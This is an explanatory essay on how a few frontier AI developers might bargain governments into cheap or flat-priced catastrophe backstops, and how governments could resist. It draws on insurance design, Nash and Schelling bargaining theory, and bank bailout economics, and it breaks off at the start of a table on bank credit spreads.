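# How a few indispensable AI developers could bargain for lenient government backstop terms, and how governments could resist

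## What a backstop is, and which of its terms can be negotiated

A government backstop is a public promise to pay losses above a set amount. Governments have made such promises for risks that private insurers would not cover alone. The United States has covered nuclear accidents this way since 1957 and terrorism since 2002, and the United Kingdom has covered terrorism since 1993. A backstop for artificial intelligence (AI) is still a proposal. Its advocates want the state to cover losses from an AI catastrophe that the responsible company and its insurers could not pay. It would mainly concern frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the most capable level available. Because these companies are few and governments rely on them for economic and security goals, they might get the backstop free, at a low price, or at a single price that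 ignores how much risk each of them creates.

### Why private insurance falls short

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, with help from the insurance broker Aon. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed the story and added that another source put the figure significantly lower, though all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI faced. Businesses that only use AI can buy less. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the top limits of specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported ceiling. EconoFact notes that some of the settlement is Anthropic's own money, though how much is unclear.

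Estimates of the total exposure run far higher, but they come from interested parties. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars. The head of one such insurer, Testudo, said cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its planned share offering, which the National Law Review quotes, that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. The quoted passage gives no dollar figure, and companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from later shareholder lawsuits, so this one leans towards caution.

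Insurers have trouble covering AI partly because one mistake can cause many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million or $500 million, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The coverage gap*. CSIS quotes him as saying that they cannot afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten of them a year, or $100 million, and will almost never see more than twenty. Now suppose that all 1,000 companies run the same AI model and that one defect would hurt them all at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 billion bill, and it must hold capital against that bill or stop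 selling.

The AI market looks more like the shared-model case. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 80 percent of deployments relying on three model providers. Insurers also lack the loss records they would normally use to set prices, and many older policies do not mention AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers expressly cover some losses, now exclude others, and may cover still others only because the policy wording does not mention them.

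Even so, Trout and colleagues expect private markets to withstand catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain. That is an estimate of what the market could bear in one disaster, whereas the $300 million policy is what insurers have reportedly agreed to sell to one developer. The difference affects the price of a backstop, because a government that begins paying at $300 million takes on a great deal of risk that private firms might have carried.

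The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey dispute that there is a lasting shortage of AI insurance. They argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow, as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS grants that recent products give the argument some support, but replies that cyber insurance took roughly twenty years to mature and that a backstop that never triggers would cost nothing. Such a backstop would require no payout, but it would still be valuable to the company that holds it, just as fire insurance is valuable to the owner of a house that never burns. The evidence for Abraham and Sharkey's view comes from ordinary claims and small policy limits, so it doesn't show whether insurers will cover catastrophic losses.

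### A layered design

The usual proposal makes the government the last of several payers, an arrangement modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law on nuclear accidents. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident under that law, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government stands behind both. Reactor operators pay the industry's share through retrospective assessments, which are bills due after an accident.

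CSIS reads the AI version in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* as a private retention of roughly $500 million, then an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions, then the government. A retention is the first part of a loss, which the developer or its insurer pays. The proportions are illustrative, as Trout and colleagues note beside their diagram, and CSIS cares more about the order of the layers than about the amounts. To see the order at work, set the pool at $20 billion:

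| Size of the loss | Developer and its insurers pay | Industry pool pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | nothing | nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | nothing |
| $60 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $39.5 billion |

The nuclear arrangement would not transfer easily to AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, so a $13 billion layer comes to about $130 million for each. If five frontier developers shared a $20 billion pool, each would owe $4 billion, and the one that caused the disaster might already be insolvent. A reactor accident also happens in one known place, while a defect in a model could hurt thousands of businesses at once, which makes it harder to agree on whether a catastrophe has occurred. CSIS therefore wants the law to specify in advance what kind of failure counts, how large the losses must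 be and who certifies them. As a warning, the paper cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack that caused it about $1.4 billion of losses was an act of war. They settled in January 2024.

The people behind the AI sketch have a stake in it. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents with limits of up to $50 million and promotes its own safety standard, AIUC-1. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC and another of the 37 authors, told Fortune (2025) that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". A public promise to take the worst losses would make AIUC's business safer to expand. Other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, for Aon, and for Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which could benefit from a backstop. Kalinich, whose remarks supply much of the public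 evidence of a shortage, is also an author. The authors state that those other than Trout do not necessarily agree with every claim. CSIS is not a wholly independent check, since the nonprofit Fathom sponsored its research and also has an author on the AIUC report. The layering may still be sound, but the size of each layer deserves close scrutiny, because the authors' employers would gain from a government layer that starts at a low level of losses.

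### Three kinds of public support

In public debate, the word "backstop" covers several kinds of government support that pay different people. Under a liability backstop, the government pays people harmed by an AI system once the developer and its insurers have paid their share. Under a debt guarantee, it pays the company's lenders if the company cannot repay what it borrowed, such as money to build data centres. The guarantee lowers the company's interest rate but does not compensate injured people. In a rescue, the government puts money into a failing company, usually to keep its services running and often without having promised to do so. OpenAI executives' 2025 remarks about a federal backstop concerned infrastructure financing, but *Capital Risk Debate Fuels Calls for Government AI Backstop*, an article by the certification vendor AI CERTs, conflates this with insurance.

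One kind of support can partly substitute for another. When the government pays victims, their claims no longer threaten to bankrupt the developer, so lenders and shareholders benefit as well. A government that refuses to cover liability may still end up paying for a rescue. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly promise not to bail out critical sectors, so taxpayers already carry part of the risk and receive nothing for it. They argue for a formal backstop partly because a government that commits to support beforehand can ask for something in return.

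A legal limit on liability need not involve public money. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends that AI developers' liability for catastrophes be limited to a fixed sum, strict (victims need not prove fault) and exclusive (the law assigns it to the developer alone). The limit works as a backstop if the government pays the losses above it. Otherwise, victims bear those losses, and the developer still gets the same relief.

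### The terms on the table

A government can be generous through any of the following terms, and only the premium level is easy for outsiders to see.

| Term | What the two sides settle | What a developer would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Premium level | How much the company pays for the promise | Nothing, or less than the expected payout |
| Variation with risk | Whether a more dangerous company pays more | One price for all, if it is among the riskier companies |
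| Retention | How much of a loss the company or its insurer pays first | A small amount |
| Ceiling | The most the government will pay | A very high one, or none |
| Safety conditions | Which tests, security measures and disclosures the company owes | Those it already meets |
| Repayment after a loss | Whether companies reimburse the government | No repayment |
| Exclusions | Which losses fall outside the promise | Very few |
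| Expiry date | When the terms lapse | A date decades away, if the terms are good |

These terms can substitute for one another. The fair premium equals the government's expected payout for a company, before expenses and any charge for bearing risk. For each possible loss, the government pays the part above the private layers, up to the ceiling. The expected payout is the sum of these payments, each multiplied by the probability of the loss. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss and a separate 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion loss. If the government pays only above $20 billion, its expected payout is 1 percent of $80 billion, or $800 million a year. If it pays above $10 billion, the expected payout is 2 percent of $10 billion plus 1 percent of $90 billion, or $1.1 billion a year. A developer that negotiates the lower starting point without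 a change in the published premium therefore gains $300 million a year in expected coverage. A ceiling reduces the expected payout. If the government pays above $20 billion but never more than $50 billion, its expected payout falls to $500 million a year, and the larger disaster would leave $30 billion of damage that neither the private layers nor the government covers.

Other terms are harder to calculate this way. Congress has extended Price-Anderson to 2065. A similar term for AI would fix today's conditions for some forty years, although the length of task that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, by the estimate that Trout and colleagues use. They also list security requirements and transparency mandates among the safety conditions a government could demand in return for a backstop. They call the American terrorism programme a straight subsidy, with evidence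 that it has encouraged risk-taking, while the nuclear scheme has brought the government modest net revenue. That revenue is weak evidence of a fair price, because a premium for a very rare loss looks profitable every year until the loss happens. The odds are even harder to estimate for AI, which is one reason CSIS would prepare a backstop but introduce it in stages until loss data exist.

### Lenient prices and flat prices

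A premium is lenient if the government collects less on average than it expects to pay, and flat if every company pays the same amount, or the same rate per unit of size, whatever its risk. A premium can be one without being the other. The table covers three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, whose backstops would cost the government an expected $1 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion a year. It shows the subsidy each would receive, meaning its expected cost minus its premium, under three pricing schemes.

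| Developer | Expected cost | Subsidy at a flat $2 billion | Subsidy at a flat $1 billion | Subsidy at half of expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | −$1 billion | none | $0.5 billion |
| B | $2 billion | none | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| C | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Total | $6 billion | none | $3 billion | $3 billion |

The flat $2 billion price exactly covers the government's expected cost overall, so it is not lenient, but A overpays by $1 billion and C underpays by the same amount. The flat $1 billion price is lenient. A price set at half of expected cost is also lenient, but it still rises with risk.

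The flat price also gives developers less reason to invest in safety. Suppose C could halve its expected cost by spending $500 million a year on precautions. Under a risk-based premium equal to expected cost, it would save $1.5 billion, more than the precautions cost. Under the flat premium its price would stay the same, so only its retention, its reputation and any safety conditions would give it reason to spend the money. If membership is voluntary, A has reason to leave. B and C then cost $5 billion and pay $4 billion, so the government raises the price to $2.5 billion each. B then leaves, and C remains alone at $3 billion. Economists call this adverse selection. Compulsory membership would keep A in, but A would go on paying for C. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory scheme with risk-based fees, which officials would set from surveys of experts, including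 the developers. Such fees would rest on judgment, and the developers would have a say in what they pay.

All three developers gain from a lenient price, but only the riskier ones gain from a flat price that covers total cost. How far a government has to give way on either depends on whether it needs the agreement more than the developers do. Electric utilities refused to build nuclear plants until insurance limited their potential losses, so a government that wanted nuclear power had to respond. Frontier developers have gone ahead with far less insurance than their potential losses would require. They can set aside investors' money for claims, and because a bankrupt company cannot pay, losses beyond their assets would fall on other people. But they also have reasons to want a deal, since Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public and investors are asking about uninsured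 risks. If a disaster happened without an agreement, the government would have to leave victims unpaid or negotiate a rescue during the emergency.

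## Bargaining theory: how dependence lowers the price of cover

The price of a negotiated backstop would depend heavily on what each side could do if talks failed. Economists have studied the same problem in wage disputes, house sales and trade between states. Their standard model gives a price based on estimates of what each side stands to gain and lose.

### From two fallbacks to a price

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked which bargain two rational people of equal negotiating skill would accept. He measured each person's gain against the outcome without cooperation. They would reject a bargain if another was better for both of them. If their situations were identical, they would gain equally. Removing options they had not chosen would not change their choice. The only bargain that meets all three conditions is the one with the largest product of the two gains. When the two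 can pay each other in money, this bargain gives them equal profits. Two people dividing $10 would take $5 each, since 5 × 5 is 25 while 6 × 4 is 24.

Equal bargaining skill is a strong assumption, and economists often let the shares differ. The economist Rasmusen gives a reason for starting from an equal split anyway. In his model, a tougher negotiator runs a higher risk that the talks collapse. The side with the larger share would lose more from a collapse, so it has less reason to be tough. This moves the split closer to equal, though unequal bargaining strength still produces unequal shares.

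To apply this to a backstop, write B for what a firm gains in a year by operating with cover, before it pays the premium P, and d for its fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement. The government values having the firm in operation at V, expects to pay C for the firm's losses, and is left with g if the talks fail. An agreement leaves the firm with B − P and the government with V − C + P. Together they get this much more than their fallbacks:

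S = (B − d) + (V − C − g)

The premium has dropped out, because it only moves money from one side to the other. If the firm ends up with its fallback plus a share s of the joint gain, then B − P = d + s·S. Rearranging gives the price:

P = B − d − s·S

The government's dependence affects the premium through g. If the government learns that a breakdown would leave it a billion dollars worse off than it had thought, S rises by a billion and, with an equal split, the premium falls by half a billion, even if the firm's risk has not changed.

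### Three firms, separately and together

Suppose there are three frontier developers, with all amounts in billions of dollars a year. Each gains 6 from operating with cover, gets 0 without a deal, and costs the government an expected 2. The government values having three developers at 30, two at 28, one at 20 and none at 0, so it would lose 2 if one left, another 8 if a second left, and another 20 if the last one left. The government and each developer split the gains from a deal equally.

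Suppose each firm bargains separately, taking the other two deals as agreed. If one firm walks away, the government loses 2 in value by dropping from three firms to two, but it saves the 2 it expected to pay out, so it gains only the premium from a deal. The joint gain is therefore the firm's gain of 6 before the premium, and splitting it equally gives a premium of 3. The government collects 9 from the three firms, and each firm pays more than the fair premium of 2, which is the expected cost of its cover.

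If the three firms bargain together and all refuse the terms, the government has no developers. It loses 30 in value but saves 6 in expected payouts, a net loss of 24, while the firms lose 18. The joint gain from a deal is therefore 42, and each side's half is 21. Operating brings the firms only 18, so the government must pay them 3 to bring their gain to 21. The total premium is −3, or −1 per firm, so each firm gets free cover and a payment of 1.

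The same result follows from the range of premiums both sides would accept. A firm on its own would accept any premium up to 6, and the government would accept anything above 0, so they settle halfway, at 3. Acting together, the firms would accept any total premium up to 18, and the government would go as low as −24 before it preferred to do without them, so they settle at −3. The midpoint falls because the government will accept a much lower premium when the firms bargain together.

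| How the firms bargain | Premium for each firm | Total premium | Government's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 3, 3 and 3 | 9 | 33 |
| Two together, one alone | 1.5, 1.5 and 3 | 6 | 30 |
| All three together | −1, −1 and −1 | −3 | 21 |

The government's net gain is 30 in value minus 6 in expected payouts, plus the premiums. A pair of firms already pays less than the fair premium, because losing both would leave the government with one supplier and reduce its value by 10 instead of 2.

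The separate price of 3 depends on each firm believing that the other two will sign. Suppose instead that the government talks to the firms one after another, everyone can foresee the later talks, and a firm that fails to agree drops out permanently. The last firm still pays 3. Working backwards, we find that the second pays 1.5 and the first receives 0.75, because a breakdown at the start would weaken the government in all later talks. The government collects 3.75 in total, well short of 9. So keeping the negotiations apart helps the government less when nobody has signed yet.

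Separate talks preserve some link between price and risk. If the three firms have expected costs to the government of 1, 2 and 3, they pay premiums of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The premium rises by only half of the difference in cost because the two sides split the joint gain, which is smaller for a costlier firm. Suppose the riskiest firm could spend 0.7 on precautions that cut its expected cost from 3 to 2. The public would save 1, but the firm's premium would fall by only 0.5, so the firm would not take the precautions.

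A tougher government would collect more, but its premiums would reflect risk less accurately. If the firms got only a tenth of the joint gain, their premiums would be 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5, almost a flat price. A government that captured the whole gain would charge each firm the full amount the cover was worth to that firm, regardless of its risk. Negotiating strength therefore can't replace a rule that ties the premium to expected losses.

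Under joint refusal, the firms negotiate only the total price of −3 with the government and have to divide it among themselves. If they share their gains equally, each receives 1, whether its expected cost is 1 or 3. The price is then both lenient and flat, and the riskiest firm gets a subsidy of 4 while the safest gets 2. The firms could do better with charges that rewarded precautions, which would cut total losses and leave more to share, but they would have to agree on which of them is the most dangerous.

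### When joint bargaining pays

The three firms gain from acting together because the government can partly replace one with another. Horn and Wolinsky (1988) found this pattern in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, which models a company bargaining with two groups of workers. Before bargaining, the groups choose to form one union if either can do the other's work, and separate unions if the company needs both.

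Changing the government's values in the example shows why. Suppose the three firms supply parts of one system, so that the government values having all three at 30, two at 10, one at 2 and none at 0. The government now loses 20 in value if one firm walks away, so the joint gain from a deal with that firm is 6 + 20 − 2, or 24. The firm takes 12, so the government pays it 6. The three firms receive 18 in total if they bargain separately, against 3 if they merge and bargain as one. Each firm can threaten most of the system's value on its own, so the government pays three times to avert much the same loss.

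Whether suppliers gain by negotiating together depends on whether the buyer needs all of them or can replace one with another. If a chipmaker, a data-centre operator and a model developer are all essential to the same service, a government is in a weaker position when they negotiate separately, but if three developers have models that can do roughly the same work, it is weaker when they negotiate together.

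The distinction is less tidy in practice, because suppliers whose products do different jobs can still be substitutes from the buyer's point of view. Ide (2024), in *Revisting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes*, considers a shop that sells three unrelated products to customers who must spend time and money to get there. Any product that draws people in also helps to sell the others, so if the shop stocked only the first two, each would make the other more valuable. With a third product, either of the first two may bring in enough shoppers to sell it, and adding the other brings in few more. To the shop, the first two are then partial substitutes, and their makers could raise prices by merging. Products that compete for customers can also become complements to each other from the shop's point of view.

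American hospitals supply some evidence. Patients tend to value a health plan more if it includes both of two hospitals in different towns, so under the older theory a merger of the two should lower the prices insurers pay. Ide cites studies that found prices rose instead, by 17 percent at independent hospitals that joined systems from outside their market and by 7 to 9 percent in mergers across markets within one state. One explanation is that customers will accept a plan that lacks one of the hospitals but not a plan that lacks both. Other explanations are that merged hospitals negotiate better, or that competition among insurers gives the hospitals more bargaining power. After a 1998 merger in North Carolina, two insurers paid substantially more, one paid the same and one paid notably less, which suggests that the effect depends on the buyer's other suppliers. Ide treats this case as suggestive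 because little is known about the insurers.

Whether suppliers prefer to merge can also depend on the form of the contract. Horn and Wolinsky's other 1988 paper, *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger*, studied suppliers that sell to two competing companies. Milliou and Petrakis's *Upstream Horizontal Mergers, Bargaining, Vertical Contracts* (2005) used the same setting but let the parties negotiate a fixed fee as well as a unit price, instead of a unit price alone. The suppliers then preferred to stay independent. This objection matters little when one government is the buyer, but it could matter if several rival governments were competing for the same developers.

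### Whether a refusal is believable

In the example, a firm that refuses gives up 6 to avoid paying 3. It would pay the premium if the only alternative were closing down, but the government would also grant a subsidy if the only alternative were losing every developer. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes this as the heart of the problem. At any price that both sides prefer to a breakdown, at least one side would have accepted worse terms rather than have no deal, and the other side knows it. Logic alone doesn't settle the price, so it depends partly on tactics.

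A threat to stop service briefly is more credible than a threat to stop permanently. Suppose the government insists on a premium of 3 from each firm, and the three firms suspend service together for a month. They would have earned a combined 9 a year after premiums, so the month costs them 0.75. The government would have been 33 better off over the year, so it loses 2.75. If the stoppage brought the premium down to −1, the firms would together gain 12 a year, sixteen times their loss. A real stoppage would cost them more, since customers might leave for good. The electric utilities that wanted nuclear insurance in the 1950s could refuse more easily, because they had no working reactors to switch off.

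The firms would also have to trust one another. While all three hold out, the government can offer 2 to the first one that signs, which would leave that firm with 8 instead of the 7 it would get from a joint deal. The government then already has a developer, so the remaining two pay 1.5 each if they bargain as a pair. The government has paid out 2 and taken in 3, which leaves it 4 better off than under the joint deal. A joint refusal is therefore fragile unless the firms can punish whoever signs separately, or none of them expects the government to make separate offers.

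The example has so far assumed that a firm without a backstop shuts down, but a developer may have a more believable threat to carry on without the cover. The table changes that assumption for a single firm that bargains alone after the other two have agreed. With a deal, the government gets 2 in value and pays out 2, so its position before the premium is 0 in every row.

| What the firm does without a deal | Firm's fallback | Government's position without a deal | Joint gain | Premium |
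|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops operating | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Moves abroad | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Operates uninsured; the public pays none of its losses | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Operates uninsured; the public pays the 2 anyway | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Operates and expects a full rescue | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row gives exactly the fair premium. In that case the government keeps the firm's services and pays for none of its disasters, so it has no reason to offer cover for less than it costs. This is a narrow success, since the people harmed would have to bear the losses themselves.

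Once the public is likely to pay some of those losses anyway, the price drops below cost, even without collusion between firms. The row for moving abroad assumes that the government loses the firm's services but is also rid of its risks. Software crosses borders, so some of the damage could still occur at home. If the government still bore half of the expected losses, the premium would fall from 0.5 to zero. A free backstop from a foreign government would also lower the premium, by raising what the firm could earn after moving.

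The rows about operating uninsured are the realistic ones for today's frontier developers. How far the premium falls depends on how badly a developer wants cover. If investors demanded it before a share offering, for instance, operating uninsured would be worth less than 4 and the premium would rise. A law that made cover a condition of operating would push the value of the developer's fallback back towards zero.

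Nash's original model does not quite fit these cases. He assumed that neither party could affect the other's welfare without its consent, but a developer that keeps operating uninsured imposes risks on the public whether or not the government agrees. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include threats. The fallback is then no longer fixed, and each side has an interest in shaping it.

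### Rescues that nobody promised

The last row of the table is the most awkward for a government, because a firm that is certain of a rescue will pay nothing for a formal backstop. If an emergency rescue would cost the government 3 instead of the planned 2, the government would pay the firm 0.5 to accept an orderly arrangement. In this model the government can get something in return for a formal promise, as Trout and colleagues hope, only to the extent that the promise adds to what the firm already expects. To get anything, the government needs either the firm to have some doubt about a rescue or the power to compel payment.

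*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why governments usually can't solve this problem by announcing that there will be no rescue. Suppose that nobody ought to build houses on a certain flood plain, but that once the houses are there, dams and levees are worth their cost. People would live somewhere else if they believed the government would never build the levees. But they can see that it will want to protect them once enough of them have moved in, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees.

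Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott showed that it arises even when officials are well informed and, at each date, choose the best policy for the current situation, taking full account of the future. The officials ignore how people's expectations of that policy shaped earlier decisions, because those decisions have already been made.

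*Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013) applies the idea to failing companies. In its model, the threat of a costly bankruptcy motivates managers to work well, and a well-meaning government that could bind itself would leave private contracts alone. After a failure, bankruptcy is pure waste, so a government that is free to choose will step in. For an AI developer, the likely reasons to step in would be that customers had built their work around its services, or that nobody else could quickly take over its defence contracts. Managers who foresee a rescue have less to fear from a disaster, which is ordinary moral hazard.

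Governments do keep some promises that they would gain in the short run by breaking. Once an inventor has made a discovery, the public would be better off for a while if the government cancelled the patent and let everyone copy it, but people would then invent much less. Kydland and Prescott used patents as their second example and pointed out that few people would seriously propose such a policy. Patent holders can defend their rights in court, and inventors notice quickly if the state stops respecting them. Nobody has the same reason to defend a promise to let a company fail, and when the company is failing, it will join its lenders and customers in asking the government to break that promise.

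### Failing together

A government that can replace one developer may be able to let one fail. In the earlier example, the three firms' services are worth 30 in total when all three operate, 28 when two do, 20 when one does and 0 when none do. If each rescue costs 5, the government won't save a firm that fails alone, because doing so adds only 2. If two fail, it saves one, which raises the total from 20 to 28, but not the other, which would again add only 2. If all three fail, it saves two. If officials choose at random which firms to save, a failed firm's chance of rescue is zero when it fails alone, one half when two fail and two thirds when all three fail. A firm that fails would therefore prefer the others to fail at the same time.

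*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks, each of which lends to one of two industries. If only one bank fails, the other buys it and manages its loans well. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would manage the loans badly, so the regulator may find it cheaper to rescue the banks. Knowing this, the banks can raise their chance of a rescue by lending to the same industry. But a bank that survives alone can buy its failed rival at a discount, so the banks lend to the same industry only when the rescue is worth more to them than the discounted purchase.

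A government can weaken this motive by taking a large share of a rescued bank from its owners. In the model, this works only up to a point. Owners left with too little of the profit have no reason to run the bank well, so they choose projects that suit themselves. The regulator's other option is to commit to closing both banks, but it will want to break that commitment.

When one bank is large and the other small, the large bank prefers to be different, because it can buy the small one if only the small one fails and would get no bigger rescue if both failed together. The small bank is unlikely to be able to buy the large one, so it copies the large bank instead. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of American lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982 to 1984, in which regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large ones. This fits the theory, but the smaller banks might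 also have assumed that the larger ones knew more.

*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models help that can't be limited to the banks in trouble. A central bank that cuts interest rates to save them also subsidises everyone else who borrows, and it encourages the next round of risk-taking. Much of this harm is the same however many banks are in trouble, so the central bank accepts it only when a large part of the sector is at risk. A careful bank among reckless ones earns less in good years and gains little from its caution in bad ones. Banks in this model choose both how much risk to take and which risks to have in common with other banks, and they end up taking too much risk and having too much of it in common.

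The two papers differ about what a regulator could do. Farhi and Tirole find that breaking banks into smaller ones achieves nothing, because the danger comes from what banks do as a group. They would cap short-term debt, and if regulation is expensive, they would regulate only the institutions that officials would be most tempted to save. They also describe later work by Acharya and Yorulmazer, in which the government subsidises surviving banks to take over failed ones. This works about as well as a rescue after a crisis, and beforehand it rewards banks for differing from one another.

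Frontier developers could fail together for similar reasons. They might depend on the same data centres, adopt the same untested training method, or release a risky kind of product because the others had. Most of this would happen for commercial reasons anyway. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge that banks, too, have other reasons to copy one another, since a manager who makes the same mistake as his peers keeps his reputation. But a backstop that paid out only for industry-wide catastrophes would give developers another reason to herd. Herding requires no meeting, agreement or trust between developers, so it may be a likelier route to public support than a joint refusal.

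A bank's losses fall largely on its own owners, lenders and depositors, while a defect in an AI model can injure people who never dealt with its developer. A government could compensate the victims and still let the developers go bankrupt. The collective problem would then remain only to the extent that the government also needed the developers' services to continue.

### Tying one's own hands

Both the low price and the unwanted rescue come from the government's freedom to give way. Schelling thought that a negotiator could gain by giving up such freedom because, paradoxically, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller, who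 knows about the bet, can take $16,000 or keep the house.

Governments can also use legislation this way. Schelling argued that American negotiators are in a firm position when a law limits what they may accept and Congress clearly will not meet again in time to change it. If they were free to make the best deal they could, foreign governments would expect them to concede rather than let the talks collapse. A finance ministry facing the three developers would likewise be in a stronger position if the law barred it from charging less than the fair premium of 2. Each firm would still gain 4 from cover, and would sign if its only alternative was to stop operating.

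Schelling listed drawbacks to binding oneself. The seller of the house can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, developers who cannot persuade a ministry bound by law can lobby the legislature to change the law. The commitment also weakens if the law can be changed quickly. A legislature that would ordinarily take a year to amend an insurance statute might do it in a weekend after a catastrophe, when a rescue would be most expensive.

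A developer that can't move the premium can instead ask for changes to terms that the law leaves open, such as the retention, the ceiling and the list of exclusions. Schelling described a similar case, in which a union publicly commits itself to a wage and then accepts fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure. He also observed that commitments hold better when they rest on a principle than on a number. "The premium equals the expected payout" is easier to defend than any particular figure, though the officials who estimate the payout could still come under pressure.

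The agenda also matters, because a threat that would look like extortion on its own can be effective when attached to an ordinary negotiation. In Schelling's tariff example, if the delegates have authority to discuss only cheese and cars, the other side cannot easily threaten them over something else. By the same reasoning, a government would be safer if the officials who price the backstop had no say over defence contracts or data-centre permits. However, it could then no longer offer a permit in exchange for better security.

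Developers can also commit themselves in advance. Schelling borrowed the phrase "coercive deficiency" for an agency that spends its yearly budget early, so that its need for more money becomes irresistible. Similarly, a developer that puts all its cash into data centres and keeps no reserve for claims cannot pay for a disaster, so the government has the last chance to prevent the damage. The developer may have had good business reasons for spending the money. If each side commits itself to a position the other cannot accept, the talks fail even though both would have preferred a deal.

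*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling's writings on bargaining are confined by microeconomics and an American Cold War outlook, and that they misrepresent the confrontations over Cuba and Vietnam that he used to support them. This criticism weakens the case for using his theory to predict what a particular government would do in a crisis. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that officials will find it easier to refuse concessions when the law forbids them.

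### What the models leave out

The calculations above treat the government as one bargainer with a single set of values. But a minister who faces elections may care more about a shutdown this year than about a payout that will probably fall to a successor. That makes the fallback worse for the minister than for the country, which would lower the premium. Public anger at subsidies for rich companies would raise it, and a minister could encourage that anger to make conceding impossible.

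Governments also deal with frontier developers repeatedly, as customers, regulators and tax collectors, so a concession over insurance would change what the developers expected in the next dispute. Schelling pointed out that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has to think of its reputation in later accidents. A government that expects to deal with many companies over many years has the same reason to stand firm. But its reputation helps less if standing firm once would lose it every supplier it has. The developers have reputations to protect too, and customers might look for alternatives to a company that had once suspended service to win a subsidy.

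Perhaps the most serious omission is unequal knowledge. Nash assumed that each side fully understands the other's preferences, and the three-firm example also assumes that everyone knows each firm's expected cost. Developers will often know more than officials about how their own models have behaved in testing. When the firms bargain separately, one with an expected cost of 3 that persuades the government its cost is only 1 pays 2.5 instead of 3.5. Its cover then costs the public more than it pays, even though the government believes it has made a profit. Each side may also misrepresent its fallback. A developer has reason to exaggerate how easily it could move abroad, and a government that wants a good price has reason to play down how much it depends on the firm.

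## Large banks: what being too big to fail was worth, and what they paid

Large banks are the closest real example of firms that expect a rescue nobody has promised. For decades, investors have lent to the biggest banks on the assumption that the government would probably step in, and economists have tried to estimate what that assumption is worth. The same banks also pay for a formal guarantee, deposit insurance, so there is a record of what governments have been able to charge.

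### How an expected rescue becomes money

Lenders charge a bank for the losses they expect. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2014), in its *Global Financial Stability Report*, sets this out in one line:

credit spread = q × (p × S + (1 − p) × L)

A bank's credit spread is the interest it pays above a safe rate. In a given year, the bank has a chance q of getting into serious trouble and, if it does, a chance p of being rescued by the government. Lenders lose a share S of their money if the government rescues the bank and a larger share L if it doesn't.

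Suppose a bank has a 1 percent chance of getting into trouble each year, and its lenders would then lose 60 percent without a rescue and nothing with one. If nobody expects a rescue, lenders charge a spread of 0.6 percent, or 60 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). If they put the chance of a rescue at 80 percent, they charge only 12 basis points, which saves the bank $4.8 billion a year on $1 trillion of borrowing. The government's expected payout is also $4.8 billion a year, because it faces a 0.8 percent annual chance of having to cover $600 billion. That would be a fair premium for the cover, but the bank pays nothing.

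The saving depends heavily on how risky the bank is, as the same formula shows.

| Chance of trouble in a year | Spread if no rescue is expected | Spread if a rescue is 80 percent likely | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
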